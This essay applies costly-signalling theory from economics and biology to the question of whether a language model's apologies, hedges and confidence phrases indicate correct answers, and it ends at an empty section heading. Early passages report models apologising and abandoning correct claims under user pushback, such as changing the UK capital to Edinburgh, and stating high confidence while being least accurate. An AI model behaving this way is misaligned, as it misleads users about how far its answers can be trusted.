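# Can the style of a language model's answer show that it is reliable? The question in the light of costly-signalling theory

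## What it means for a style to signal reliability

Signalling theory is the study of how one party can learn about a hidden property of another from something observable. It took shape in the 1970s, when the economist Michael Spence used it to explain why employers value degrees (1973) and the biologist Amotz Zahavi used it to explain traits that seem to burden the animals that have them (1975). Both tied the reliability of a signal to its cost. The theory now has a new application in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People who ask a model a question often cannot tell whether the answer is right, but they can see its wording, which is often reassuring.

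Suppose an American traveller writes that their passport is "about to run out" in four months and asks whether they can still spend a week in Italy. After misreading the dates once, the model answers, "Sorry for the mix-up earlier. A passport that is about to run out can still be fine. I'm fairly confident yours has to stay valid for three months after you leave." The three-month rule is the content. The apology, the phrase borrowed from the user and the statement of confidence are stylistic features, meaning traits of wording, tone or length.

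The borrowed phrase shows that the user's message shaped the reply, but it shows very little about border rules. Between people, repeating someone's wording can be a sign of attention. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026), which measured politeness and alignment turn by turn in nearly 27,000 conversations, concludes that an AI system can reproduce the signals of cooperation while the human does the cooperative work. The statement of confidence looks more useful because it concerns the rule itself, but its value depends on how often the model produces the same words when it is wrong.

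An apology seems to show that the model has corrected something, but it makes a changed claim only a little more likely. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of 14 models, each run through 2,310 scripted conversations in which a simulated user disputes the model's first answer. An automated judge sorted the 32,340 replies by what happened to the original claim. The models apologised in 33% of replies, and in 59% of those they kept the claim unchanged. In replies without an apology they kept it about 68% of the time, judging by the paper's totals. (The judge agreed with a human annotator in 97% of cases on whether a reply contained an apology, but in only 71% on what had happened to the claim.) A change can also make a correct answer wrong. In the paper's opening example, a model apologises and changes the capital of the UK from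 London to Edinburgh because the user said London was wrong.

### Signals, cues and indices

In costly-signalling theory's terms, the model is the *signaller* and the reader is the *receiver*, who must act on what is visible. The signaller's *quality* is the hidden property that matters to the receiver. *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps* (Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen, 2018) defines a male animal's quality by its effect on the female's reproductive success, regardless of its effect on his own. For the traveller, quality is whether the three-month rule is correct. The model's general capability matters only insofar as it bears on that.

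A *signal* is a feature that exists, or has grown stronger, because of its effect on receivers. *John Maynard Smith's notion of animal signals* lists the biologist's three conditions for a signal: the trait changes another organism's behaviour to the sender's benefit, it evolved for that function, and it works through a response that evolved in the receiver. A *cue* carries information but did not arise or grow stronger because of its effect on receivers. For example, the demands of flight alone favour a certain tail length in a male barn swallow. If that length increases with his quality, a female can learn about his quality from it, even though it did not evolve to inform her. An *index* is a signal tied by some constraint to the quality it indicates, so that faking it is impossible or would do the sender more harm than good. Scratch marks high on a tree trunk are an index of a tiger's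 size because only a large tiger can reach that high.

When the terms "cue" and "signal" are applied to language models, training takes the place of evolution. A model may apologise only because people in its training text apologise at such moments, and then the apology is at most a cue. If developers reward answers that users like, and users like apologies, the apology becomes a signal. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) offers some evidence that users like apologies. In its student chat logs, apologies from the system were the strongest positive predictor of continued engagement, though this correlation does not establish that the apologies kept the students there. The distinction between cue and signal matters because a feature that is rewarded when readers like it can spread to answers that lack the quality it once accompanied.

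Indices are harder to find in ordinary answers. A proof that passes a mechanical checker comes close, but passing is a property of its content rather than its style. A reader can open a web link, but the page may not support the claim. Links are also rare compared with language that only invokes a source. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined 368,644 recorded exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable claim. Their software detected appeals to research, reports or experts in 31.9% of the answers and a written web address in 1.33%, and the two were almost uncorrelated. A manual check suggested that about a third of the detected appeals were false alarms. After adjusting for these, answers with such appeals still outnumber answers with web addresses by roughly 16 to 1.

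An *honest signal* lets receivers infer the signalled quality well enough to benefit from heeding the signal. The definition is statistical, so an honest signal can sometimes be wrong, and its sender need not be sincere. This differs from the usual meaning of "honest" AI, which *Prioritization First, Principles Second* (2025) divides into epistemic honesty (openness about the limits of the model's knowledge) and interactive honesty (consistent and ethical conduct towards users). A model with no tendency to be candid could still produce honest signals if its phrasing happened to match its accuracy.

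### Correctness, trustworthiness and internal states

Someone who calls an answer "reliable" may be describing that answer, the system that produced it, or something happening inside that system. A stylistic feature may be informative about one of these but not the others.

To indicate that a particular answer is correct, a feature has to vary from answer to answer. If a model is equally polite in every reply, its politeness cannot help anyone tell the right replies from the wrong ones. Constant politeness could in principle distinguish one system from another, if careful developers tended to build polite models. Kubsch (2026) points out in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* that people judge human speakers by their reputation, interests and past record, whereas a chatbot's plain answer offers little besides its surface. Even a well-founded judgment of the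 system would leave the traveller unsure of the passport rule, because a system that is right 95 times in 100 deserves a good deal of trust but may still have got this rule wrong. Biswas and Lin draw on a related distinction from automation research between *trust*, an attitude towards an agent, and *reliance*, the decision to act on what it provides.

The phrase "I'm fairly confident" reads as a report on the model's internal state. Such a report could be accurate even when the answer is wrong. For example, a model trained on text containing an outdated rule might have high internal certainty about that rule and report it accurately. A phrase could also accompany correct answers more often than wrong ones without reporting anything inside the model.

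A chatbot's apology could inform a user without expressing remorse, provided it followed a dependable pattern. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) opened a conversation with Microsoft Copilot by complaining that a wrong answer some days before had cost them $130. Copilot replied that it was "really sorry" and understood the frustration, before they had told it what the question was. The philosophers argue that chatbots lack the feelings, first-person beliefs and moral agency that a real apology requires. But they allow that apologetic output could inform a user about the world if a chatbot apologised more profusely for graver mistakes or refused to apologise when it had made none.

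Models' explanations of themselves call for similar caution. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) confronted six leading models with their errors in guessing an author's age and asked them to explain their reasoning. DeepSeek V4 named its own stereotyping in 68 of 114 sessions, far more often than any other model, and had the lowest accuracy of the six.

### How a model produces a sentence

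A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token given the text so far, and the system picks one, appends it and repeats. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The resulting model continues documents but does not yet answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the example of a base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 prompted with the opening of a sentence about the US president in 2006. The model supplied the name George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009.

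Developers turn such a model into an assistant by training it further. They first fine-tune it on examples of instructions and good responses. They then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare alternative answers, a second model (the reward model) is trained to predict their preferences, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model. Lambert describes this preference stage as largely a matter of style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. A newer method rewards answers that can be verified, such as solutions to mathematics problems. The assistant's tone thus reflects the habits of human writers and the tastes of raters, and neither guarantees that the model is likely to be right when its answer includes "fairly confident".

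Generating the phrase costs next to nothing. *AVIS* (2026), a paper on allocating computation in models that handle images and text, approximates the language model's work for one answer as

computation ≈ average cost per token × (tokens in the context + tokens generated).

The computation a standard language model uses to generate a token does not depend on the token's meaning. Standard models "spread FLOPs uniformly across input sequences" (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2024, *Mixture-of-Depths*), where a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. (The design proposed in that paper does vary the amount from token to token, within a fixed total.) A sentence with "certainly" therefore takes as much computation to generate as the same sentence with "perhaps", provided the two words take up the same number of tokens. An apology adds a few tokens. Long reasoning before the answer can add thousands,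 but a model can write a confident sentence without it.

### Calibration and the likelihood ratio

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of correct answers. A well-calibrated model that labels a thousand answers "70% sure" gets about 700 of them right, and its accuracy matches its stated confidence at every other level too. Verbal hedges such as "probably" or "I'm fairly confident" are harder to assess because they have no fixed percentage. Hedging is a habit of communication, and a model can hedge constantly and still be badly calibrated. In the age-guessing study, DeepSeek V4 was the least accurate of the six models and stated the highest confidence.

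Calibration alone does not make a phrase useful for sorting answers. A model that is right 80% of the time and marks every answer "80% sure" has perfect calibration, and its reader still has no means of telling the good answers from the bad. The measure that captures this is the *likelihood ratio*:

likelihood ratio = share of correct answers with the feature ÷ share of wrong answers with the feature.

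A likelihood ratio of 1 means that the feature carries no information about whether the answer is correct. Otherwise, the reader multiplies the prior odds of a correct answer by the ratio to get the new odds. If a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, the prior odds are 4 to 1. If it uses a confident tone in 90% of its correct answers, the new odds for a confident answer depend on how often it uses that tone in its wrong answers.

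| | Tone in 85% of wrong answers | Tone in 30% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers with the tone | 720 of 800 | 720 of 800 |
| Wrong answers with the tone | 170 of 200 | 60 of 200 |
| Likelihood ratio of the tone | 1.06 | 3 |
| Chance of a correct answer, tone present | 81% | 92% |
| Chance of a correct answer, tone absent | 73% | 36% |

If a confident tone appears in 85% of wrong answers, hearing it raises the chance that an answer is correct from 80% to about 81%, which is too little to act on. A reader who knew only that about 81% of confident answers are right might think the tone is informative, but nearly all of that figure comes from the model's general accuracy. If the tone appears in 30% of wrong answers, the chance rises to about 92%. The bottom row shows that when a model normally sounds confident, the absence of that tone can be much more informative than its presence.

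The same calculation applies to any feature and any hidden property. In the replies that Alnasser and colleagues collected, apologies accompany about 39% of changed claims and 30% of unchanged ones, so an apology has a likelihood ratio of 1.3 for the claim having changed.

### The argument from cost

Costly-signalling theory seems to show, without any measurement, that a language model's style cannot be an honest signal of anything. On this argument, honest signals must be costly, and style costs a language model nothing.

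The first premise comes from Spence and Zahavi, and it has been stated in more than one way. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025), a study of how people judge messages written with AI help, describes an honest signal as more reliable because it is "costlier or more difficult to fake". *Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2024) is stricter and requires that the behaviour "incur real net costs when faked". Its example is also an apology. A person who wanted forgiveness used to have to think through what they had done and whom it had hurt, and that effort was evidence that they valued the relationship. A short prompt to a chatbot now produces the same text without the effort, so the text no longer provides that evidence.

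*The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (Maynard, 2026) gives the fullest statement of the second premise. Fluency on a difficult subject takes a person knowledge and thought, and warmth takes attention they could have spent elsewhere, but Maynard writes that both are "computationally trivial" for a language model. Maynard calls such traits *honest non-signals* because they are real but lack the meaning they would have in a person. People have learned to discount familiar low-effort signals such as advertising slogans, but readers can't see how little effort a model's prose takes. Kubsch adds that a person who sounds sure risks their reputation if they are wrong, and that training a model towards what readers prefer reproduces the confident tone without that risk.

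The conclusion follows only if "costly" means the same thing in both premises. The first premise, as Wojtowicz and DeDeo word it, concerns what a signaller would lose by faking. That loss can be large even when an honest signaller spends almost nothing, as at one end of the range that Biernaskie and colleagues model. The second premise concerns the price of generating a sentence, true or false. We can't tell from that price whether a language model, or the company that trains it, loses anything when "I'm fairly confident" precedes a wrong answer.

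## Models in which cost keeps a signal honest

In the classic models of costly signalling, the cost of a signal depends on the sender's hidden quality. The model in Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) is the easiest to check by hand. An employer cannot see how productive an applicant will be, and may need a long time after hiring to find out. The employer can see the applicant's schooling, which applicants choose at a cost in money, time and effort. Spence picked job seekers because they enter the market too rarely to earn a reputation for honesty. The cost of the signal therefore has to keep them honest, as reputation does for people who deal with the same partners repeatedly.

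### Spence's job market

Low-ability workers produce 1 for the employer and high-ability workers produce 2. An amount *y* of schooling costs a low-ability worker *y* and a high-ability worker *y*/2. Schooling adds nothing to productivity in this example, so workers get it only for its effect on their pay.

Suppose employers believe that everyone with at least R units of schooling has high ability and everyone with less has low ability. They pay 2 to the schooled and 1 to the rest. More schooling than R brings no extra pay, and an amount between zero and R brings none either, so each worker chooses between no schooling and exactly R. A low-ability worker earns 1 without schooling and keeps 2 − R with it, and so stays out if

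1 > 2 − R, which means R > 1.

A high-ability worker keeps 2 − R/2 with schooling, and so buys it if

2 − R/2 > 1, which means R < 2.

Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers perfectly. Employers who hire on this belief find that every schooled worker produces 2 and every unschooled worker produces 1, so they have no reason to change their minds. Game theorists call this a *separating equilibrium* because it is stable and different types of worker send different signals.

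Suppose instead that schooling costs both types the same amount, *c* per unit. Low-ability workers forgo it only if *c*R is more than 1, the size of the raise, and high-ability workers buy it only if *c*R is less than 1. No value of *c* satisfies both conditions, so everyone buys schooling when *c* is low and no one does when it is high. (If *c*R is exactly 1, both types are indifferent and would sort themselves only by coincidence.) The table shows the choices when employers require 1.5 units.

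| Worker | Cost of 1.5 units | Pay minus cost, with schooling | Pay without schooling | Buys schooling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low ability, cost *y* | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | No |
| High ability, cost *y*/2 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1 | Yes |
| High ability, cost *y* (same as low ability) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | No |

The level of the cost matters much less. If schooling became ten times as expensive for everyone, a requirement between 0.1 and 0.2 units would still separate the workers. If a unit of schooling costs low-ability workers L and high-ability workers H, any requirement between 1/L and 1/H separates them. Near the bottom of that range, a high-ability worker spends slightly more than H/L of the raise. If schooling cost high-ability workers a hundredth of what it cost the others, they could prove their ability for about 1% of the raise.

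A difference in cost is necessary for separation but does not guarantee it. In one of Spence's examples, schooling comes only in lumps of one or three units. One unit costs low-ability workers no more than the raise, so it does not deter them, and three units cost high-ability workers more than the raise. The difference in cost must also correspond to the quality that the receiver cares about. A credential that costs less for people with one kind of ability can be informative for jobs that need that ability and useless for other jobs.

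Honest signalling can leave everyone worse off. If half the workers have low ability and nobody signals, employers pay everyone the average, 1.5. When schooling separates the two groups, low-ability workers get 1, and high-ability workers keep less than 1.5 after the cost of schooling. A high-ability worker who alone gave up schooling would be paid only 1. Raising the requirement from 1.1 to 1.9 makes high-ability workers spend more without sorting workers any better. The model does not determine which requirement employers use, so two groups with identical abilities can face different ones. If employers came to expect 1.1 units from men and 1.9 from women, their experience with the workers they hired would confirm both expectations, and a man with 1.5 units would be paid 2 while a woman with the same schooling would be paid 1.

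### When everyone sends the same signal

Even with Spence's original costs, the signal may not separate the workers. In a *pooling equilibrium*, all types send the same signal. Suppose again that half the workers have low ability. Employers regard unschooled workers as a random mixture and pay them 1.5, and they pay 2 only to workers with at least 1.2 units of schooling. A high-ability worker who got 1.2 units would have 1.4 left after the cost of schooling, which is less than 1.5, so nobody gets any. If employers had instead assumed that all unschooled workers had low ability, the same requirement would have separated the two types.

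Workers can also pool by all buying the signal. If employers pay 1.5 to anyone with 0.4 units and 1 to anyone without, low-ability workers who buy keep 1.1 and high-ability workers who buy keep 1.3, so all of them buy. This outcome does not require the two groups' costs to differ. Spence concludes that a job requirement can persist even though it conveys no information.

An employer facing such a pool cannot use the credential to choose between applicants, because every applicant has it and its likelihood ratio is therefore 1. An employer who paid a premium above 1.5 for it would lose money on average. Employers may still think less of an applicant without the credential, but in this equilibrium they never meet one, so they never test that belief.

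### Zahavi's handicap

Zahavi began with traits that seem too burdensome to have evolved. Darwin had attributed the peacock's plumes to female preference without explaining why females would have that preference. The statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher later suggested that a preference could reinforce itself, because females who chose attractive males would have attractive sons. Zahavi (1975), in *Mate Selection*, objected that an ornament exaggerated beyond any link with quality should lose its appeal, because females who kept choosing by it would get worse mates than females who judged by other traits.

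Zahavi proposed that a male's ornament tests his quality. Long, brilliant plumes make a peacock easier for predators to see and may make it harder for him to escape, so a male who carries them and is still alive has shown that he can bear the burden. Zahavi argued that this harm, which earlier biologists had treated as a side effect of being attractive, makes the ornament worth attending to and serves to "exclude bluff". The female also loses something, since an unburdened male with the same genes would be a fitter mate, but she cannot recognise him. A display designed to reveal a male's whereabouts with as little effort and danger as possible would not show his quality. Zahavi applied the idea to bright plumage, risky song and oversized territories, but wrote that these cases did not prove the principle.

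This argument also depends on a difference in cost between strong and weak males. Suppose the two kinds are equally common, all of them grow long plumes, and 80% of the strong and 20% of the weak survive. Four out of five survivors are then strong. If the plumes instead killed the same share of each kind, whether 50% or 90%, half the survivors would still be strong. Zahavi assumed the difference in cost, writing that good-quality birds can take larger risks.

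Penn and Számadó (2019) recount in *The Handicap Principle* that other biologists were sceptical. John Maynard Smith pointed out that a choosy female's offspring inherit the handicap along with the good genes, and that it was not at all obvious which would matter more. Three early mathematical models, including one by Maynard Smith, found no support for Zahavi's version. Richard Dawkins objected that if selection favoured traits because they were costly, it ought to produce males with one leg and one eye. In the 1980s Mark Kirkpatrick's genetic models also found no support for Zahavi's version, while Andrew Pomiankowski found that a related mechanism could work under restricted conditions.

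Zahavi had meanwhile changed the argument. In a 1977 letter he suggested that males adjust their ornaments to their condition, and that a handicap of a given size costs a high-quality male less. In this version, a weak male grows shorter plumes rather than growing long ones and dying of them. Longer plumes would harm him more than they helped, much as schooling would for a low-ability worker, who therefore stays out of school. Penn and Számadó regard this as a separate hypothesis from the handicap principle, although Zahavi and most later biologists treated the two as one.

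### Grafen's marginal-cost condition

In *Biological Signals as Handicaps*, Grafen (1990) modelled the idea as a game between males and females. A male has a fixed quality *q* and a level of display *a* that he can vary. A female sees *a* but not *q*, and estimates his quality as *p*. His fitness depends on all three, and hers falls whenever her estimate is wrong. The male need not choose consciously; he "chooses" a display in the sense that natural selection could have tied a different level to his quality. Grafen looked for a rule of display and a rule of interpretation that are *evolutionarily stable*, meaning that once everyone follows them, no male gains by displaying differently and no female gains by interpreting differently.

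Such a pair of rules exists if extra display lowers a male's fitness, a higher estimate raises it, and the trade-off between the two is more favourable for better males. Write *w*₁ for the change in fitness from a little more display and *w*₂ for the change from a slightly higher estimate. The conditions are then

*w*₁ < 0, *w*₂ > 0, and *w*₁/*w*₂ increases with *q*.

Because *w*₁ is negative, an increasing ratio moves towards zero, which means that better males lose less for each unit of benefit. This holds if a higher estimate benefits good males at least as much as bad ones and a given increase in display harms good males less.

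The condition applies to marginal cost, which is the cost of displaying slightly more from a given level. Total cost can be higher for better males, because they display more. In Grafen's worked example, a male of quality *q* who displays at level *a* survives with probability *q* raised to the power *a*, and the lowest level of display is 1. Raising display from 1 to 2 cuts the chance of survival from 80% to 64% for a male with *q* = 0.8, a loss of one fifth, and from 40% to 16% for a male with *q* = 0.4, a loss of three fifths.

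For one degree of female choosiness that Grafen plots, with *q* running from 0.2 to 0.8, the formulas give the worst male, who displays at the minimum, a 20% chance of survival. A male with *q* = 0.5 displays so much that his chance drops to about 9%. The best male's display lowers his chance from 80% to about 21%, hardly better than the worst male's. The best males still have the highest overall fitness, because the matings they win more than make up for the danger. A biologist who looked only at which males died would have trouble seeing that the display was honest.

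Grafen also proved a converse result, which came closer to Zahavi's claim. If a system is stable, males gain from a higher estimate of their quality, and better males display more, then the display must be accurate, costly, and costlier at the margin for worse males. Females who misread the display would do worse than females who read it correctly, so at equilibrium they read it correctly. Every male would still gain from a higher estimate, so only cost can stop him from displaying a little more. Since better males stop at a higher level, the extra display must be less costly for them.

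Grafen concluded that Zahavi's major claims "are thus vindicated" and that a character which signals quality "must be a handicap". Many biologists considered the matter settled. Penn and Számadó report that citations of Zahavi rose after 1990 and that the handicap principle became the leading explanation of honest signals in textbooks and in neighbouring fields such as anthropology. They argue that Grafen's model supports only Zahavi's 1977 argument. Each male in the model invests only as much as benefits him, which is hard to describe as waste. They also find the model virtually identical to Spence's, which Grafen cites as the start of signalling theory in economics but does not analyse.

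The popular summary, that signals are honest because they are costly, leaves out the marginal condition. Grafen's theorem shows that if a signal is stable, its cost must differ between signallers. A signal can still be costly without being honest, as when schooling costs everyone the same. Honest signallers also do not always have to bear a cost. *Honest signalling made simple*, by Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues, attributes the cost they bear in Grafen's model to the particular cost function he used. Biologists still dispute how much of the handicap principle holds if this is right.

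### What the models assume

In all three arguments, receivers cannot observe a quality of the signaller, and the signaller would gain from being overrated. The arguments differ in how much they specify about the receiver.

| | Spence | Zahavi (1975) | Grafen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden quality | Productivity at work | Quality as a mate | Any male quality that matters to females |
| Conflict of interest | Every worker wants the higher wage | Every male wants to be chosen | Every male gains from a higher estimate |
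| Receiver's response | Pays what workers with that schooling produce on average, and learns from each round of hiring | Prefers large ornaments because they reveal better mates | Makes the estimate that loses her the least fitness |
| What holds back low quality | Schooling costs more than the raise | Death under the burden | Further display costs more than a higher estimate is worth |

Signals need a cost to stay honest only when the signaller and receiver have conflicting interests. Grafen gives the example of worker honeybees whose mother mated only once. Their interests don't conflict, so their signals about food or the temperature of the hive can be clear without being costly. His theorem covers only what he calls persuasive signals, where the signaller gains when the receiver's estimate is high, whether or not it is accurate.

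The receiver's ability to adjust matters just as much. If females could not change how they read a display, it would go on fooling them and would show nothing about quality. Some deception can survive even when receivers respond as well as they can. Grafen considers a second group of males for whom display is much less costly than for others of the same quality. These males display more than their quality warrants, and females who cannot tell the groups apart have to judge each male by the average quality of all males with the same display. A few such males make the display less informative, and too many make the signalling system break down.

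### How costly animal signals are

Studies of the animals that made the handicap principle famous have not produced clear evidence for it. Számadó and Penn have argued for years that biologists should abandon the principle, and they restate the case with Zachar in *A general signalling theory* (2025). Their list of studies that failed to find the predicted costs includes two on the peacock's train, by Askew (2014) and by Thavarajah and colleagues (2016), and work on the bowers of male bowerbirds. For the begging calls of nestlings, they cite a study by McCarty (1996) and a review by Moreno-Rueda (2006). Penn and Számadó had already cited the same work on trains and begging in an earlier review, against the assumption that signals are very costly to produce. The two reviews share two authors and much of their evidence, so they amount to one critical reading of the literature.

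Low costs weaken Zahavi's original argument most, because carrying a train that hardly hinders a peacock is a poor test of his strength. Their effect on Grafen's model is harder to judge. The model is about fitness, but most researchers have measured the energy or effort that a signal takes, and a display that takes little energy could still attract predators. The model also depends on how the cost of a little more display differs between good and poor signallers, which an average for the whole population does not show. Penn and Számadó themselves note that very few researchers have tried to test Grafen's models.

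Correlations with survival are also hard to interpret. Males with larger ornaments often live longer, according to work by Jennions, Møller and Petrie that Penn and Számadó cite. This is compatible with the ornament being a handicap, because healthy males may both grow larger ornaments and survive better in spite of them. For this reason, Grafen warned against looking for a simple negative correlation between ornament and survival.

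Begging by chicks shows that a signal can sometimes be honest even when it costs every signaller the same. Grafen suggested, without testing it, that begging might be a handicap, assuming that parents want to feed the chicks that are growing best and that wasted energy harms small chicks most. Chisausky and colleagues present a different model, in which parents want to feed the hungriest chicks. Suppose begging costs any chick 1 unit of fitness, perhaps through the risk of attracting a predator, and the extra food is worth 3 units to a hungry chick and half a unit to a full one. Only the hungry chick gains by begging. In Spence's model, equal costs could not separate the workers because the raise was worth the same to all of them. Signallers must therefore differ in cost relative to benefit, as in Grafen's ratio, so measuring cost alone cannot show whether begging is honest.

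Experiments that alter the signal come closer to testing the models. In 1982 Malte Andersson changed the tail lengths of male widowbirds, and Számadó and colleagues read the results of this and similar studies as evidence that large ornaments are beneficial investments rather than wasteful handicaps. But Zahavi and Grafen also expected large ornaments to bring more matings. Under the models, though not under a simple "longer is better" view, a male given a larger ornament than he would have grown should lose fitness on balance, and a poor male should lose more than a good one. Grafen suggested measuring fitness by manipulating individuals in an otherwise unaltered population. Such a study would have to count survival as well as matings, and compare males whose quality the researchers had established independently of the ornament.

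## Models in which a free signal is honest

A signal can be honest and cost an honest sender nothing, as long as a false signal would cost its sender more than it gains. Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, proved this for signallers and receivers with conflicting interests. In their simplest example, a signaller can advertise any quality up to its true one for free, but dies if it advertises more. Every signaller would like receivers to overrate it, but exaggerating would kill it and understating its quality would gain it nothing. Each therefore advertises its true quality, and the threat of death keeps them all honest without any of them dying.

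Honesty in this game depends on the *cost of deviation*, which is what a signaller would lose by sending a signal that its quality does not warrant. In Spence's job market, this is the cost of schooling for a low-ability worker. The cost for a high-ability worker is separate and can fall to zero without making the signal less informative.

### How large the penalty must be

Suppose a false claim gains its sender 1 unit. Receivers catch one false claim in ten, and a sender they catch keeps the gain but pays a penalty F. On average a false claim is then worth

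1 − 0.1F,

which is negative only if F is more than 10. With a penalty of 12, a liar loses 0.2 per false claim on average, and a true claim is still free. If senders respond to this incentive, nobody lies and nobody pays. A researcher who measured only what the senders spend would find an honest signal with no cost.

In general, the penalty has to exceed the gain from lying divided by the chance of detection. If receivers caught half of all false claims, the penalty would have to be more than twice the gain, and if they caught one in a hundred, more than 100 times the gain.

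True claims are not free if receivers sometimes punish them by mistake. Suppose an honest sender also gains 1 from being believed, and receivers wrongly punish 1% of true claims. An honest sender then expects to lose 0.01F per claim, so a penalty F above 100 would silence honest senders as well as liars.

| Chance of a penalty for a false claim | Chance of a penalty for a true claim | Penalties that deter only liars | Average cost of a true claim at the lowest such penalty |
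|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | Above 10 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | Above 2 | 0 |
| 10% | 1% | Between 10 and 100 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 5% | Between 10 and 20 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 10% | None | – |

The last row corresponds to schooling that costs every worker the same. A penalty that is the same for true and false claims cannot separate them, however large it is.

### Why honest males pay in Grafen's model

Honest males in Grafen's model bear a high cost because of the way he assumed cost to rise with display. A male increases his display until a little more would cost him as much as he would gain from a higher estimate of his quality. For the signal to be honest, he must stop at the level that matches his true quality. This fixes how steeply the cost rises at that level, but his total cost also depends on how it rises across all the weaker displays. If the cost stays almost flat up to the level that matches his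 true quality and then climbs sharply, he bears almost no cost.

Grafen's formula for survival does not allow such a sharp turn. Lachmann and colleagues call it a "strong and arbitrary constraint". They replaced it with a smooth function that turns sharply near each male's true quality. Signalling then reduced honest males' fitness by less than 0.01 on the model's logarithmic scale, or about 1%.

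They allow that some natural signals may be costly. A signal's cost may come from physiology or predators, and it need not rise sharply in the right place. If begging attracts predators to hungry and well-fed chicks alike, for example, their analysis still predicts that honest begging will be costly.

### Receivers who punish

Punishment by receivers can produce the sharp rise. In the paper wasp *Polistes dominulus*, more broken facial spots indicate a better fighter. The spots probably take few resources to produce. Chisausky and colleagues cite work by Tibbetts, Dale and Lindsay showing that other wasps are much more aggressive toward weak fighters with broken spots. The black bibs of male sparrows are an older and more disputed example.

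According to Lachmann and colleagues, sparrows can use a low-cost badge because a rival that doubts it can check by moving closer or starting a fight. Peacocks cannot, because a peahen choosing a mate for his genes would have to wait to see whether her offspring survived and reproduced, and by then she could not punish the male. They therefore predict low-cost signals where interests coincide or where receivers can verify the claim, and costly signals elsewhere.

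Penalties imposed by receivers may also keep signals honest for longer than production costs do. Natural selection favours signallers that can make the same signal at a lower cost, which can eventually make the signal unreliable. Signallers cannot lower a penalty that others impose, and receivers have little reason to lower it. But a severe penalty makes misunderstandings more harmful. If sparrows often misread each other's badges, honest birds will also have to fight, so selection should favour badges that are easy to read.

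Human language depends on this kind of enforcement because no fixed cost for a word would suit every statement the word appears in. Lachmann and colleagues imagine someone asking a relative for food with the six words "goat", "rabbit", "apple", "one", "two" and "three". If "two" were costly enough to stop a person who needs one goat from asking for two, it would be too costly to use when asking for two apples. A penalty for a false request avoids this problem because it applies to the whole statement and leaves the words free.

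Listeners also punish some errors more than others. If a dealer says that a car gets 30 miles per gallon and it gets 20, the buyer may sue or tell other people. A dealer who said 10 would have been just as wrong, but the buyer would have little reason to complain. The penalty therefore rises sharply when the dealer overstates the mileage, which is the lie a dealer is tempted to tell, but not when the dealer understates it.

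A listener can also punish a liar by no longer believing them. Chisausky and colleagues cite Rich and Zollman's (2016) model of such repeated dealings. In the example above, a sender who is caught would lose all future dealings with that receiver, so those dealings would have to be worth more than 10 to deter a lie. If each is worth 0.5, the sender must expect more than 20 of them. People can increase the punishment by telling others who has lied. Lachmann and colleagues expect costly signals to persist where these sanctions are weak, as when people meet only once, nobody can check the claim, or the liar gains more than the expected punishment would take away. They call their account of language a sketch, and it does not explain why anyone would take the trouble to punish a liar.

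### Signals with zero or negative cost

*Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) derives a general formula for the costs that keep a signal honest. In its model, the receiver has a resource such as food, and a signal amounts to a request for a quantity *z* of it. The receiver does best by giving an amount *ẑ*, which depends on the signaller's hidden quality. The signaller's fitness is *B* + *T*, where *B* is the benefit from the resource and the *trade-off function* *T* covers every other effect of making the request.

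The signal is honest if the signaller's fitness is highest when it asks for exactly *ẑ*. At that point the slope of fitness must be zero and the curve must bend downwards. Writing *T* as a series around *ẑ* turns these conditions into

*T* = *D* − *B*′(*z* − *ẑ*) − (½*B*″ + ε)(*z* − *ẑ*)² + …,

where *B*′ and *B*″ are the first and second derivatives of the benefit at *ẑ* and ε is any positive number. The term with *B*′ cancels the signaller's gain from asking for slightly more. The squared term makes fitness fall on both sides of *ẑ*. *D* is the value of *T* when the request is honest, so it measures what the honest signal itself adds to or takes from fitness. It can have any value, because adding a constant to a curve raises or lowers the peak without moving it sideways.

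Suppose the receiver's best gift to one signaller is 2 units and each unit is worth 1 to the signaller, so *B*′ is 1 and *B*″ is 0. With ε set to 1, the signaller's fitness is as follows.

| Amount requested | Honest signal costs 0.5 (*D* = −0.5) | Honest signal is free (*D* = 0) | Honest signal brings 0.5 (*D* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

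Asking for 2 units is best in every column. For a signaller whose quality warrants 3 units, the curve is centred on 3 instead. When *D* is zero, that signaller can ask for 3 units for free, but a signaller who warrants only 2 loses 2 units of fitness by doing so. When *D* is positive, the honest signal has a negative cost, so it would benefit its sender even if no receiver responded.

Fitness in biology is often a product, such as the chance of survival times the number of matings. *D* then also appears in the other terms of the formula, so it is no longer independent of them, but honest signals can still be free or beneficial. Earlier models ruled this out by assuming that cost rises steadily with the strength of the signal and that the worst signallers send no signal and incur no cost. Under these assumptions, any signal must have a cost.

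The formula shows that suitable trade-offs exist mathematically, but not that any real signaller faces them. Because *D* can take any value, predicting the cost of an honest signal requires further assumptions. The theory also does not show that a population will reach the honest equilibrium rather than a dishonest one. Számadó and colleagues point out that the strength of the signal need not rise or fall steadily with quality, so signallers of two different qualities could send equally strong signals, and a receiver could not tell them apart.

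### Cues and indices

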